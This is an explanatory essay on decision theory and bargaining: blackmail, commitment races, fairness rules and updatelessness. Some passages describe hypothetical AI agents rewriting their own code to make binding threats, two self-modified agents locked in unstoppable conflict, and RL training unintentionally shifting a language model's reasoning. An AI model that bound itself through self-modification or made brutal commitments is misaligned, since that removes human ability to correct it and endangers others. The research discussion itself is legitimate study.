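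The agent also faces a logical difficulty when it compares its options. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes an agent whose decision function f gives the output b for a problem x. To evaluate a different output c, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) were c. But f is a fixed mathematical function, so f(x) = c is as impossible as a false sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory theory of such suppositions, and they assume that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on what. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the correct diagram from observation and experiment.

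The Countess can avoid most of this difficulty. If the Baron forms his prediction by studying her, her policy helps cause that prediction in the ordinary way. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. The predictor might observe eye movements, body language or brain activity, all of which the agent's way of deciding could affect. Changing the agent's decision theory beforehand could therefore change the prediction. This is enough for updateless causal decision theory to recommend refusing. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The logical difficulty remains serious when the players' decision procedures match but neither player has observed the other.

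### Whether it is rational to carry out the policy

Even if refusing is the best policy, it is not obvious that a victim should refuse once the policy has failed. Parfit's threat-ignorer is in this situation when the man with the bomb has his lapse of memory and demands a coconut. Acting on the disposition that freed the threat-ignorer from slavery would now only get him killed, so Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it.

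On this view, a disposition to act irrationally can be worth having. A rich eccentric might offer someone a fortune to take a pill that makes the taker believe the earth is flat. That person might have an excellent reason to take the pill, but the reason would not make the belief any more rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between being rewarded for how one decides and being rewarded for what one does. They imagine a predictor who gives money only to people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They call this unfair because it rewards a particular decision procedure, and the reward isn't evidence of whether that procedure is good. A blackmailer cares only whether his victim will pay, not which theory she follows, so anyone who predictably refuses gets the same protection. They also think that a correct theory should recommend its own use. Causal decision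 theory fails this test because, by its standards, the Countess should stop following it if she has the chance before the Baron forms his prediction. Some causal decision theorists accept this and see nothing wrong with it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he refereed for a journal that rejected it, did not convince him. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, and he calls the advice to refuse "insane". She might not have been blackmailed if she were the kind of person who refuses, but she is being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side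 can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under the formula for poor predictions, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Even then, refusing saves the victim less than $1 on average. Functional decision theory therefore recommends paying most realistic blackmailers, as Schwarz does. It differs from Schwarz when the predictor is accurate enough, because he would still pay.

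He also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Whether they do depends on which people one counts, as shown by the Countess's payoffs when the Baron's predictions are 99% accurate.

| | Countesses who pay | Countesses who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive a threat | 99% | 1% |
| Average payoff of all of them | −9.9 | −1 |
| Average payoff of those who receive a threat | −10 | −100 |

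A reader defending functional decision theory argued that it does better overall because the cases where it does worse are rarer than the cases where it does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents often do better on average if they follow it. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is to compare what people get in the same decision problem, however they came to face it. The payers do better on that test because the comparison starts once the letter has arrived. Both rows of the table are correct, and the payoffs can't determine which measures rationality.

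In another reply, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that a blackmailer has to consider what his target would do before deciding whether to threaten her, so a person who seems to be facing a threat may be only the hypothetical victim in his reasoning. If she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's reply explains why a policy of refusing has good results, but it doesn't show that a real victim who has received the letter should care about those results.

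In another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore tells him to have children. A reader replied that the father and grandfather must have faced the same problem, so the story contradicts itself if every generation follows the theory perfectly. Schwarz answered that he had meant a case with some chance of error, which avoids the contradiction.

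This is a good objection to letting everything that shares one's procedure vary with one's choice. It has less force against refusing blackmail. A man who follows updateless causal decision theory asks only what his own policy affects, and it can't affect his father, so he has no children and is happier. A Countess who follows the same theory still refuses blackmail from a Baron who has studied her.

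Schwarz suggests that an agent can get the benefits of refusing without a new decision theory, by having different preferences. If the Countess is so proud that giving in would feel worse than the scandal, refusing is her best response. In the game's payoffs, her pride would have to lower the value of paying by more than 90. The Baron can see that she would refuse, so he leaves her alone. Schwarz thinks that evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. Pride works like the Baron's bond, since it makes her prefer a refusal that would otherwise leave her worse off. But a proud Countess would also refuse an unresponsive Baron, whom a calculating Countess would pay.

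A proposal posted online tries to reconcile the two sides by treating functional and updateless decision theory as theories of commitment. Decision theory would still cover what it is rational to choose in a given situation, while a theory of commitment would cover what a person should bind her future self to do, even if doing it will then be irrational. She can make a general commitment to always act as it would have been best to have bound herself to act, and she has good reason to make it as soon as she thinks of it. From then on, she refuses threats in the same cases as a functional decision theorist.

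This fits Parfit's view of the threat-ignorer, and it explains why Schwarz can reject the theory and still agree that the disposition is useful. It also brings back a condition that functional decision theory was meant to remove, because the Countess must have made her general commitment before the Baron studied her, or he will have predicted that she pays. The proposal's author thinks that this hardly matters for people, because nobody predicts them accurately enough to distinguish someone who has made the commitment from someone who would make it when the time came. However, the Baron can make the same general commitment, and it would bind him to his threat, since that is what it would have been best for him to have committed to.

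## When both players reason acausally: prediction, logical order and commitment races

Once the Baron has bound himself this way, he and the Countess are each following the policy that works best if the other responds to it. So she refuses, he exposes her, and each loses 100.

Some blackmailers who predict well reason differently. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a researcher who has the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and can predict it perfectly. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He is very cautious and releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay, so he never releases it against an agent that would refuse.

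Now suppose a second researcher has the same virus and predicts just as well. The only difference is that the first lets his decision depend on his prediction, while the second resolves to release the virus against every trading agent, whatever its source code. He expects the agents' designers to foresee this and build agents that pay. He gains $100 million from each agent that pays and loses $150 million on each that refuses, so he profits overall if more than 60% of them pay.

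A designer who doesn't know which researcher her agent will meet is in the same position as a Countess who can't tell which kind of Baron she faces. With these losses, refusing is the better policy if the chance of meeting the second researcher is below two thirds. But that chance depends on how many researchers expect designers to give way, which depends on what designers expect of researchers.

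### Logical order

Which player gives way depends on the logical order of their decisions, not on who decides earlier, because each may decide long before meeting the other. Logical order is the order in which players' decisions depend on each other through reasoning and prediction. A player's decision comes first in this order if the other player's decision depends on it and it doesn't depend on the other player's decision.

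A game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, shows how this differs from clock time. A man and a perfect predictor sit in separate rooms, and each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars. Otherwise they both get nothing. The man knows that his opponent will predict him. If he writes 9, the predictor can get $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing anything higher. So he writes 9 and the predictor writes 1. (As in the ultimatum game, he has to leave the other player something, so he doesn't write 10.)

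Even if the predictor wrote its 1 an hour before the man wrote his 9, the 9 comes first in logical order. The predictor chose 1 because it predicted the 9, whereas the man would have written 9 without knowing anything about the predictor's number.

Oddly, the better predictor loses. Two ordinary people who couldn't predict each other would probably write 5 each, so perfect foresight costs the predictor $4. In matching pennies, the predictor would win every round with the same foresight. It loses in Slepnev's game because the man can leave it something worth taking, and he knows that it will take whatever is left.

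To do better, the predictor has to stop adjusting to every number the man might write. The table shows what the man should do if he knows the predictor's policy.

| The predictor's policy | The man's best number | Payoffs (man, predictor) |
|---|---|---|
| Write whatever pays most, given his number | 9 | 9, 1 |
| Write 5 whatever he writes | 5 | 5, 5 |
| Bring the total to 10 if he writes 5 or less, otherwise write 5 | 5 | 5, 5 |
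| Write 9 whatever he writes | 1 | 1, 9 |

The second and fourth policies don't use prediction. The third uses it only when it helps. For example, if the man writes 3, the predictor writes 7. All three work only if the man knows the policy and responds to it. If he assumes that a perfect predictor will take what he leaves, and writes 9 without considering its policy further, the predictor gets nothing by holding out for 5.

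So the predictor does well only if the man can predict it. And if he can, he might also choose a policy with this in mind, and write 9 whatever the predictor's policy is. When the players can reason about each other equally well, neither decision has to come first. Each player would like the other to treat its decision as fixed and respond to it. If both act as if the other will do this, they both write 9 and get nothing.

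### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo describes how this can turn into a race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He is concerned with a kind of agent that he calls a "consequentialist". In ethics, a consequentialist judges acts by their results. Kokotajlo uses the word more narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care about history, including whether somebody deliberately arranged its options to exploit it. We can set out his argument in six steps:

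1. Consequentialists are bullies. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate.
2. They are also cowards. They respond to whatever incentives others have set up, so they give in to credible threats.
3. If one consequentialist learns of another's commitment while still free to choose, it will therefore conform to that commitment.
4. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.
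5. The earlier an agent commits, the less it knows and the less it has thought.
6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and then neither can back down.

The second step has an exception for reputation. Even a consequentialist won't hand over his lunch money to a bully if he expects that paying will invite more bullying. The argument is about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter.

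In the third and fourth steps, "before" refers to an agent's subjective timeline, not the clock. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point it submits to the commitments it has learned about so far. It can also learn about them by thinking. A driver who works out by reasoning alone that a certain sort of opponent always goes straight is in the same position as one who sees her opponent's steering wheel on the road. Thinking more may therefore reveal a commitment that she will give way to, which is a reason to commit before thinking any further.

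This pressure competes with the ordinary reasons to think before acting. Suppose two people will divide $10 next year, and each can commit today or study the problem first. Someone who commits today will demand $9 from anyone who is still undecided and a fair share from anyone who has already committed. If both commit today, their hasty ideas of a fair share clash 30% of the time and they get nothing; otherwise they get $5 each. If both study first, they clash only 5% of the time. If only one commits today, the other discovers this while studying and accepts $1. The table lists one player's average payoff.

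| | The other commits today | The other studies first |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit today** | $3.50 | $9.00 |
| **Study first** | $1.00 | $4.75 |

Each player does better by committing today, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both studied instead. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means stopping thinking and committing. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or end the game by taking most of it. Both gain if the pot grows, but each wants to take it just before the other would.

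One objection is that people seldom carry out terrible threats, so we have little reason to expect other agents to do so. Kokotajlo, who is mainly worried about advanced artificial intelligence, answers that a program could commit itself by altering its own code, whereas people can hardly ever bind themselves so firmly. A program might also be better able to prove its commitment, harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. And people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, which would have been dangerous if she had been able to make binding commitments.

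Kokotajlo says he isn't certain this is a big problem, but the argument shows that consequentialists, as he defines them, have an incentive to commit too early. The damage depends on how often early commitments are incompatible.

### Two ideas of fairness

Early commitments can clash even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in a war that neither can stop.

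He gives no numbers, but a small example shows how two reasonable rules can give different results. Ada and Ben are astronomers who share a telescope for a ten-hour night. Ada gains 1 from each hour she gets and Ben gains 2, but Ben can use only five hours because his star then sets. If they can't agree, the telescope stays off and both get 0. With Ada's payoff first, the possible outcomes fill the area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0).

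The Nash solution is the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains. Here that is five hours each, which gives Ada 5 and Ben 10, for a product of 50. If Ada took another hour, the product would fall to 48 (6 × 8), and if she gave one up, it would fall to 40 (4 × 10).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the highest payoff each could get. Ada could get at most 10 by using the whole night, and Ben could get at most 10 from his five hours, so the solution gives them equal payoffs. Ada gets 6⅔ hours and Ben gets 3⅓, for a payoff of about 6.67 each.

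The two solutions differ because they follow different principles, neither of which is plainly unreasonable. Suppose that Ada's old camera could also run for only five hours. Both solutions would then give each astronomer five hours. Now she buys a camera that can run all night. The Nash solution stays the same, because none of the new possibilities has a higher product, and possibilities that nobody chooses shouldn't affect the result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her more, because the most she could hope for has doubled.

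Suppose Ada has bound herself to switch off the telescope if she gets less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give her, and Ben has done the same with the Nash solution. She insists on 6⅔ hours and he insists on five, a total of 11⅔ hours in a ten-hour night. They end up at (0, 0), although each would have gained a lot under either rule, and each regards the other as the bully. If they had chosen the opposite rules, their demands would have left 1⅔ hours unclaimed. But when they committed, they might not have known that they would share a telescope or which rule would suit them.

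They could try to avoid this with a more flexible commitment, such as "when we meet, we will agree on the facts and then apply some recognised rule of fairness". They would no longer be bound by what they believed years earlier, but they would still have to choose the rule, which was what they disagreed about. They could also add exceptions for other people's rules. Kokotajlo replies to such proposals that it can take a long time to think of the right exceptions, and that a coward may realise along the way that some opponent will threaten her regardless, and make an exception for him too.

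### Whether good reasoners would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. A sensible agent would refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, and making the demand earlier wouldn't change that. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said this was why he had restricted his argument to consequentialists in the narrow sense. He worries that people might build such agents anyway. In textbook accounts of rationality, a player should choose the best response to what others do, and an agent might already be caught in a race by the time it knew better.

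Another reply to Yudkowsky is that an agent that carries out a threat to its own detriment need not be foolish, since it may be acting on a commitment that looked worthwhile when it was made. A player who refuses unfair offers may expect a sensible opponent to adapt to that policy, but the opponent may have a policy of punishing refusal and expect the player to adapt instead. Each is trying to shape the other's incentives, and the argument for either policy depends on the other side being the one that adapts.

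*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion, after training on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The training used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards. This is an initial demonstration on one model, but it suggests that training can push a system towards the way of reasoning that makes commitment races possible, without anyone intending it.

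An older reply, from a 2009 discussion, uses acausal reasoning. If the other player reasons as I do, they will also decide to think less if I do, so I can't expect to be the only one who commits early. In the $10 example, suppose the other player makes the same choice as I do with probability r. Studying first is then worth 4.75r + (1 − r) to me, and committing today is worth 3.5r + 9(1 − r), so studying is better if r is above about 86.5%. Two copies of one program would therefore both study, but two strangers might well not, because even a player who accepts the argument needs to be very confident that the other reasons in the same way.

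*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) concerns interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating or otherwise acting on each other causally. According to one comment on experiments with language models in this area, some recent models reason about what similar agents would choose, which seems to help them avoid betraying exact copies of themselves. But a model that merely expects others to reason like itself can be exploited by models that don't.

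*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that players don't need to hurry, because another player's commitment can't influence an agent until the agent simulates that player. An agent can therefore think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then simulate the other player. Both sides will still have committed without knowing the other's commitment, so the post also proposes milder punishments.

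Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. If each had claimed 60%, and so destroyed whatever the other took beyond 40%, both would have ended up with 20% under the same rule. Without the extra half-point penalty, a greedy player would risk nothing. He could claim 70%, get it if the other side claimed only 30%, and still keep 49% if the other side claimed 51%, just as he would have with a modest claim. With the penalty, a small disagreement about fairness causes a small loss instead of an all-out conflict.

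The first half of this proposal is weaker because it assumes that an agent can work out a good commitment without imagining the other player accurately, which is hard when the commitment is supposed to suit that player. The post's author first put the chance that the solution works at 75%, and three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to give way to an opponent that has become like the rock with a word written on it, unable to change its demand, if the opponent became a rock without foreseeing that the agent would give way. This exception seems safe because it can't encourage anyone who didn't foresee it. But if many agents make the exception, turning into a rock without thinking becomes a winning strategy and the race begins again.

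A commenter answered that a refusal is aimed at the person who decided to become a rock, and that the rock is only what remains of that person. If most rocks were once greedy bargainers, everyone would come to suspect and refuse rocks, and becoming one would no longer help. This works only if the decision to become a rock depends in some way on how others would later respond. The original poster thought this might be possible even for a fairly simple bargainer who couldn't simulate anyone, if complicated minds decide such things by simple rules that the bargainer can imagine. He remained unsure whether commitment races end fairly.

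Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and believed that everyone who worked on it had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. He thought the answer might just be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or races in some cases and trades in others. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

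If Dai is right, the problem is more serious than some agents being badly built, because even someone who wanted to build an agent that handles commitment races well wouldn't know what to build.

### Policies that depend on starting beliefs

An updateless agent doesn't give in merely because it has seen a commitment, but updateless decision theory may still not be the missing theory. The agent follows the policy that looked best before its observations, and which policy looked best depends on its prior, the beliefs it started with.

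Counterfactual mugging is an example of how much this can matter. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks a woman for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, but only if she would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 to her on average, so an updateless woman pays even after seeing the coin land heads. If she had started out 95% sure of heads, the same policy would have been worth −$45, and she would refuse. Two people who follow the theory perfectly can therefore see the same coin land heads and make opposite choices because they started with different beliefs about the toss.

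The stranger could also replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. Someone who has never calculated the digit would give even odds, while someone who has would be certain. So the theory must also specify how much thinking the agent should have done before it fixes its prior. The output of another player's decision procedure is also a fact of this kind. An agent that fixes its prior very early may commit to something stupid, but one that waits may already have worked out that its opponent is stubborn, and then giving way looks like the best policy.

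Chicken illustrates the effect of different priors. Suppose a driver thinks her opponent will yield to her with probability h and will otherwise go straight whatever she does. A policy of going straight gives her h − 10(1 − h) on average. A policy of swerving gives her 0 if he yields and −1 if he doesn't, which averages h − 1. Going straight is better if h is above 90%. If both drivers start out 95% confident, both go straight and crash, though neither has misapplied the theory. If one starts at 95% and the other at 80%, the more confident driver goes straight and wins because the other swerves.

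An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, which is why the Countess could safely open the Baron's letters. But learning more doesn't remove the dependence on the prior, since the two confident drivers would crash even if each could read the other's mind on the way. A driver also can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned about her opponent, he can influence it, and if it doesn't, she still relies on her prior.

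Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. The obvious remedy is to let an agent revise its prior when it discovers that it overlooked something. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong entry last edited in May 2026, describes this approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

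*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken between a driver called Alice and a perfect predictor, who moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor has gone straight, and −10 in a crash. Her policy is to go straight whatever happens. An ordinary predictor foresees this and swerves.

But some predictors are "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is. Alice doesn't think of this possibility until she sees the predictor coming straight at her. If she had known about crazy predictors and given them a probability of p, her policy would have been worth −10p to her on average, compared with −1 for swerving whenever the predictor goes straight, so swerving would be better if p were above 1/10.

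If she is closed-minded, she ignores her discovery, keeps to her policy, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them. This differs from updating on the fact that the predictor went straight, which would make a crazy predictor seem much more likely. If her revised prior is above 1/10, she swerves.

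An ordinary predictor can foresee that too. If it goes straight, Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, so the predictor wins a game it would have lost if she were closed-minded. A closed-minded Alice is safe from ordinary predictors only because she is willing to crash into crazy ones. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They think the agent should accept the risk.

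They also point out that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily and so respond to it more reliably. Alice would have to do this before her opponent predicts her, relying on the possibilities she had thought of by then.

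## Refusing often enough to make an early demand unprofitable

In the game with the crazy predictor, Alice either always goes straight or swerves for any opponent who might be crazy. She could instead swerve most of the time and go straight just often enough that an ordinary predictor gains nothing by trying to make her swerve. Yudkowsky proposes this kind of policy as his answer to commitment races and explains it with the ultimatum game.

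### The acceptance rule

Suppose a responder thinks the fair division of $10 is $5 each. The proposer demands d dollars for himself, where d is more than 5. If she accepts with probability q, he gets qd dollars on average. She wants this to be less than the $5 he could have had by proposing an equal division, so she sets q slightly below 5/d. Her own average payoff is then just under (10 − d) × 5/d dollars.

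| He demands | She accepts (just under) | He gets on average (just under) | She gets on average (just under) | She would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The proposer can't escape the rule by committing earlier, because the responder's probability of accepting depends only on the size of his demand. A demand for $9 earns him less than $5 on average, whether he settled on it this morning or ten years ago. Sending a clerk who can't change the terms doesn't help either, since she treats the clerk's demand like any other.

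If she accepted a demand for d dollars with probability exactly 5/d, every demand above $5 would earn him $5 on average, and he would have no reason to be fair. If she lowers that probability by one percentage point for demands above $5, a demand for $6 earns him $4.94 on average and a demand for $9 earns him $4.91, so he does best by asking for $5.

A responder who refused every offer below $5 would deter greedy proposers too. But she would get nothing from a proposer who demanded $6 by mistake or because he thought it fair, whereas refusing only some of the time would get her about $3.33 on average. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so that an offer of $4 succeeds 40% of the time. The proposer would still do best by offering $5, but the responder would then refuse half of all fair offers.

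The rule is itself a threat in Parfit's sense, and she has to refuse whenever the dice roll requires it. The rule deters the proposer only if he foresees that she will do so and responds in his own interest.

The same calculation works for Chicken. Both drivers would get 0 on average if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver has instead committed to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver gets p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is negative if p is below 10/11. The other driver should therefore go straight slightly more than one time in 11. She then averages about −1.82 against a committed opponent, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

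### How often to refuse blackmail

The Baron in *The Blackmail Equation* gains from his threat only if the Countess pays more than 10 times in 11, so she can deter him by refusing slightly more than 9% of the time. The crime boss gains from blackmail unless the mayor refuses at least 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time.

Suppose a threatener gains g if the victim gives in and loses k by carrying out the threat. If she refuses with probability r, threatening her gives him g(1 − r) − kr on average, so she deters him if r is above g/(g + k). This threshold doesn't depend on her own loss. The two thresholds differ because the Baron would lose ten times what he hopes to gain, while the boss would lose only a twentieth. A larger demand raises the threshold. If the Baron asked for 99 instead of 10, the Countess would have to refuse about half the time.

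The next table shows what each victim gets on average if the threat comes anyway.

| | Always pays | Refuses just often enough to deter | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countess | −10 | −18.2 | −100 |
| Mayor | −10 | −95.7 | −100 |

The Countess can deter demands with little loss to herself by refusing only some of the time. Always refusing is better for her than always paying only if the chance that the Baron is unresponsive is below 10%. Refusing one time in 11 is better than always paying as long as that chance is below 55%. For the mayor, partial refusal raises the limit only from 10% to about 10.4%.

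The victim has to know the threatener's payoffs to use the formula. If the Countess thinks the scandal would cost the Baron 100 when it would really cost him 1, she refuses one time in 11 instead of ten. According to a longer account of the rule, posted online, a victim who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should refuse outright. Even certain refusal can't deter a boss who could sell the secrets to a newspaper. He gains by carrying out the threat, so k is negative and the threshold is above 1, which no probability of refusal can reach.

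### Proposers who never adjust

Suppose a share u of proposers in the ultimatum game demand $9 whatever happens. The rest predict how each responder will act, and demand $9 from those who are certain to accept it and $5 from everyone else. A responder who always accepts faces a demand for $9 every time and gets $1. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule gets an average of about 5/9 of a dollar from each stubborn proposer and $5 from each of the others, so her overall average in dollars is 5(1 − u) + (5/9)u, or 5 − (40/9)u.

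| Share of stubborn proposers | Always accepts | Refuses in proportion | Refuses everything below $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $4.56 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $1 | $2.78 | $2.50 |
| 80% | $1 | $1.44 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $1 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

When u is below 0.9, refusing in proportion is better than always accepting. This threshold holds if the responder can't tell which proposers are stubborn, everyone cares only about money, and the other proposers predict her perfectly and are content with $5. It also requires that u stay the same whatever responders do.

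The assumption that u is fixed is fairly safe under the rule, because a proposer who makes himself stubborn gets slightly less than $5 from her and so gains nothing. If she could recognise stubborn proposers and always accepted $1 from them, she would gain only about 44 cents each time, but she would give other proposers a reason to become stubborn.

The assumption of perfect prediction matters more. Suppose a proposer can't tell responders apart, and some of them accept any offer. If he demands $9, he gets $9 from each of these and an average of $4.91 from each of the others, assuming they subtract one percentage point as above. Demanding $9 is then better than demanding $5 even if only one responder in 45 accepts any offer.

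Yudkowsky had noticed this difficulty in a 2013 discussion, writing that the penalty for unfairness must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make greed worthwhile. If one responder in ten accepts anything, the others must accept a demand for $9 less than 51% of the time to deter it, instead of less than 56%. If more than five in nine accept anything, the others can't deter the demand even by always refusing it.

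People also have other ways to protect those who can be exploited. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is about two players who disagree about what is fair. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both cooperate in every round and 8 if both betray in every round.

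Suppose one program treats 12 each as fair, while the other treats 13 for itself and 11 for the first as fair. The first should reject that split, because accepting it would reward the other for a self-serving standard of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both then get more than 8, and the other program still gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to an equal split. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. The acceptance rule does this on average, by refusing low offers at random. A responder who accepts $4 slightly less than five times in six gets about $3.33 on average, and the proposer gets slightly less than $5.

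Yudkowsky assumed that each player had some definition of a fair outcome. Fairness is hard to define because players' payoffs have no common unit. Doubling all of a player's payoffs changes none of its choices, so "equal payoffs" has no fixed meaning.

In a reply to the post, Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. If Ada and Ben, the astronomers with one telescope and a ten-hour night, used this method, Ben's rule would give Ada a payoff of 5, which takes five hours, and Ada's rule would give Ben 6⅔, which takes 3⅓ hours. The telescope would be off for the remaining 1⅔ hours, a sixth of the night, whereas their original commitments left it off all night.

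Armstrong's method leaves each player's payoff entirely up to the other. Ben would neither gain nor lose by adopting a greedier standard, but it would hurt Ada. One commenter worried about "pirates", players who break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Yudkowsky's method deters them because each step away from one player's idea of fairness also lowers the other player's payoff. The penalty can be tiny, and as it shrinks to zero, the result approaches Armstrong's.

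*Cooperative Oracles* turns the 2013 idea into a formal bargaining procedure. In one example, two players would each get 1 by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also imposes a penalty, insisting that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that satisfies both gives each about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would have got 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement rather than the penalty.

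The players lose more if both base their chance of refusing on how unfair they find the offer and each rolls their own dice. Suppose each thinks that they deserve $6 and the other deserves $4, and a mediator proposes $5 each. Each accepts with probability 4/5, so that the other would get $4 on average if the other always accepted. But both accept only 64% of the time, so each gets $3.20 on average. If they agreed to share one roll, both would accept 80% of the time and get $4 on average. If each thought they deserved $8, they would average $0.80 with separate rolls and $2 with a shared one.

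Players who meet often could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness after a refusal. However, a player who adjusts whenever others refuse can end up accepting very little from a stubborn opponent. The longer account of the rule describes children moving towards a shared standard in this way as they learn to play together, but it does not recommend adjusting with an opponent who reasons very differently.

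### Who adapts to whom

The responder's rule assumes that the proposer adapts to her, but he may expect her to adapt to him. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes an opponent who checks which idea of fairness she follows and punishes her more the further it is from his own. Suppose he thinks his fair share is $7 and refuses to deal with responders who would make that demand unprofitable. She then gets nothing if she insists on $5, but $3 if she adopts his standard. He gets $7 from every responder who adopts it and nothing from the rest, so if more than five in seven adopt it, he does better than he would with equal divisions.

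Yudkowsky replied that capable agents wouldn't compete to be the more sophisticated player. He expects them to choose policies that give neither side a reason to try to outthink the other. If an opponent insisted on competing this way, Yudkowsky would refuse any offer below $9, and no further level of sophistication would change his mind.

Soto agreed that a very capable agent could adopt such a policy, but saw no reason to think that most would. The principle that nobody should profit from outthinking the other side is itself an idea of fairness, about how to negotiate rather than how to divide the money, and agents may disagree about it too. An agent that starts out believing most others will predict it and adapt has a good reason to be stubborn. If Yudkowsky's refusal makes a stubborn opponent lose $5, Yudkowsky also loses whatever the opponent had offered.

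Soto argues that greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because some tasks don't become easier as an agent improves. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Better reasoners may find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share.

Stubbornness need not be foolish, because a commitment that turns out to be harmful may have been a good bet when it was made, as Anthony DiGiovanni told Yudkowsky. For example, a proposer who can't tell responders apart is right to commit to demanding $9 if enough of them accept anything, even though he will sometimes meet one who refuses and leaves both of them with nothing. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall,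 but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. DiGiovanni agreed but thought the claim was nearly true by definition, since others can still hurt such an agent. For example, an unresponsive Baron hurts a Countess who refuses him.

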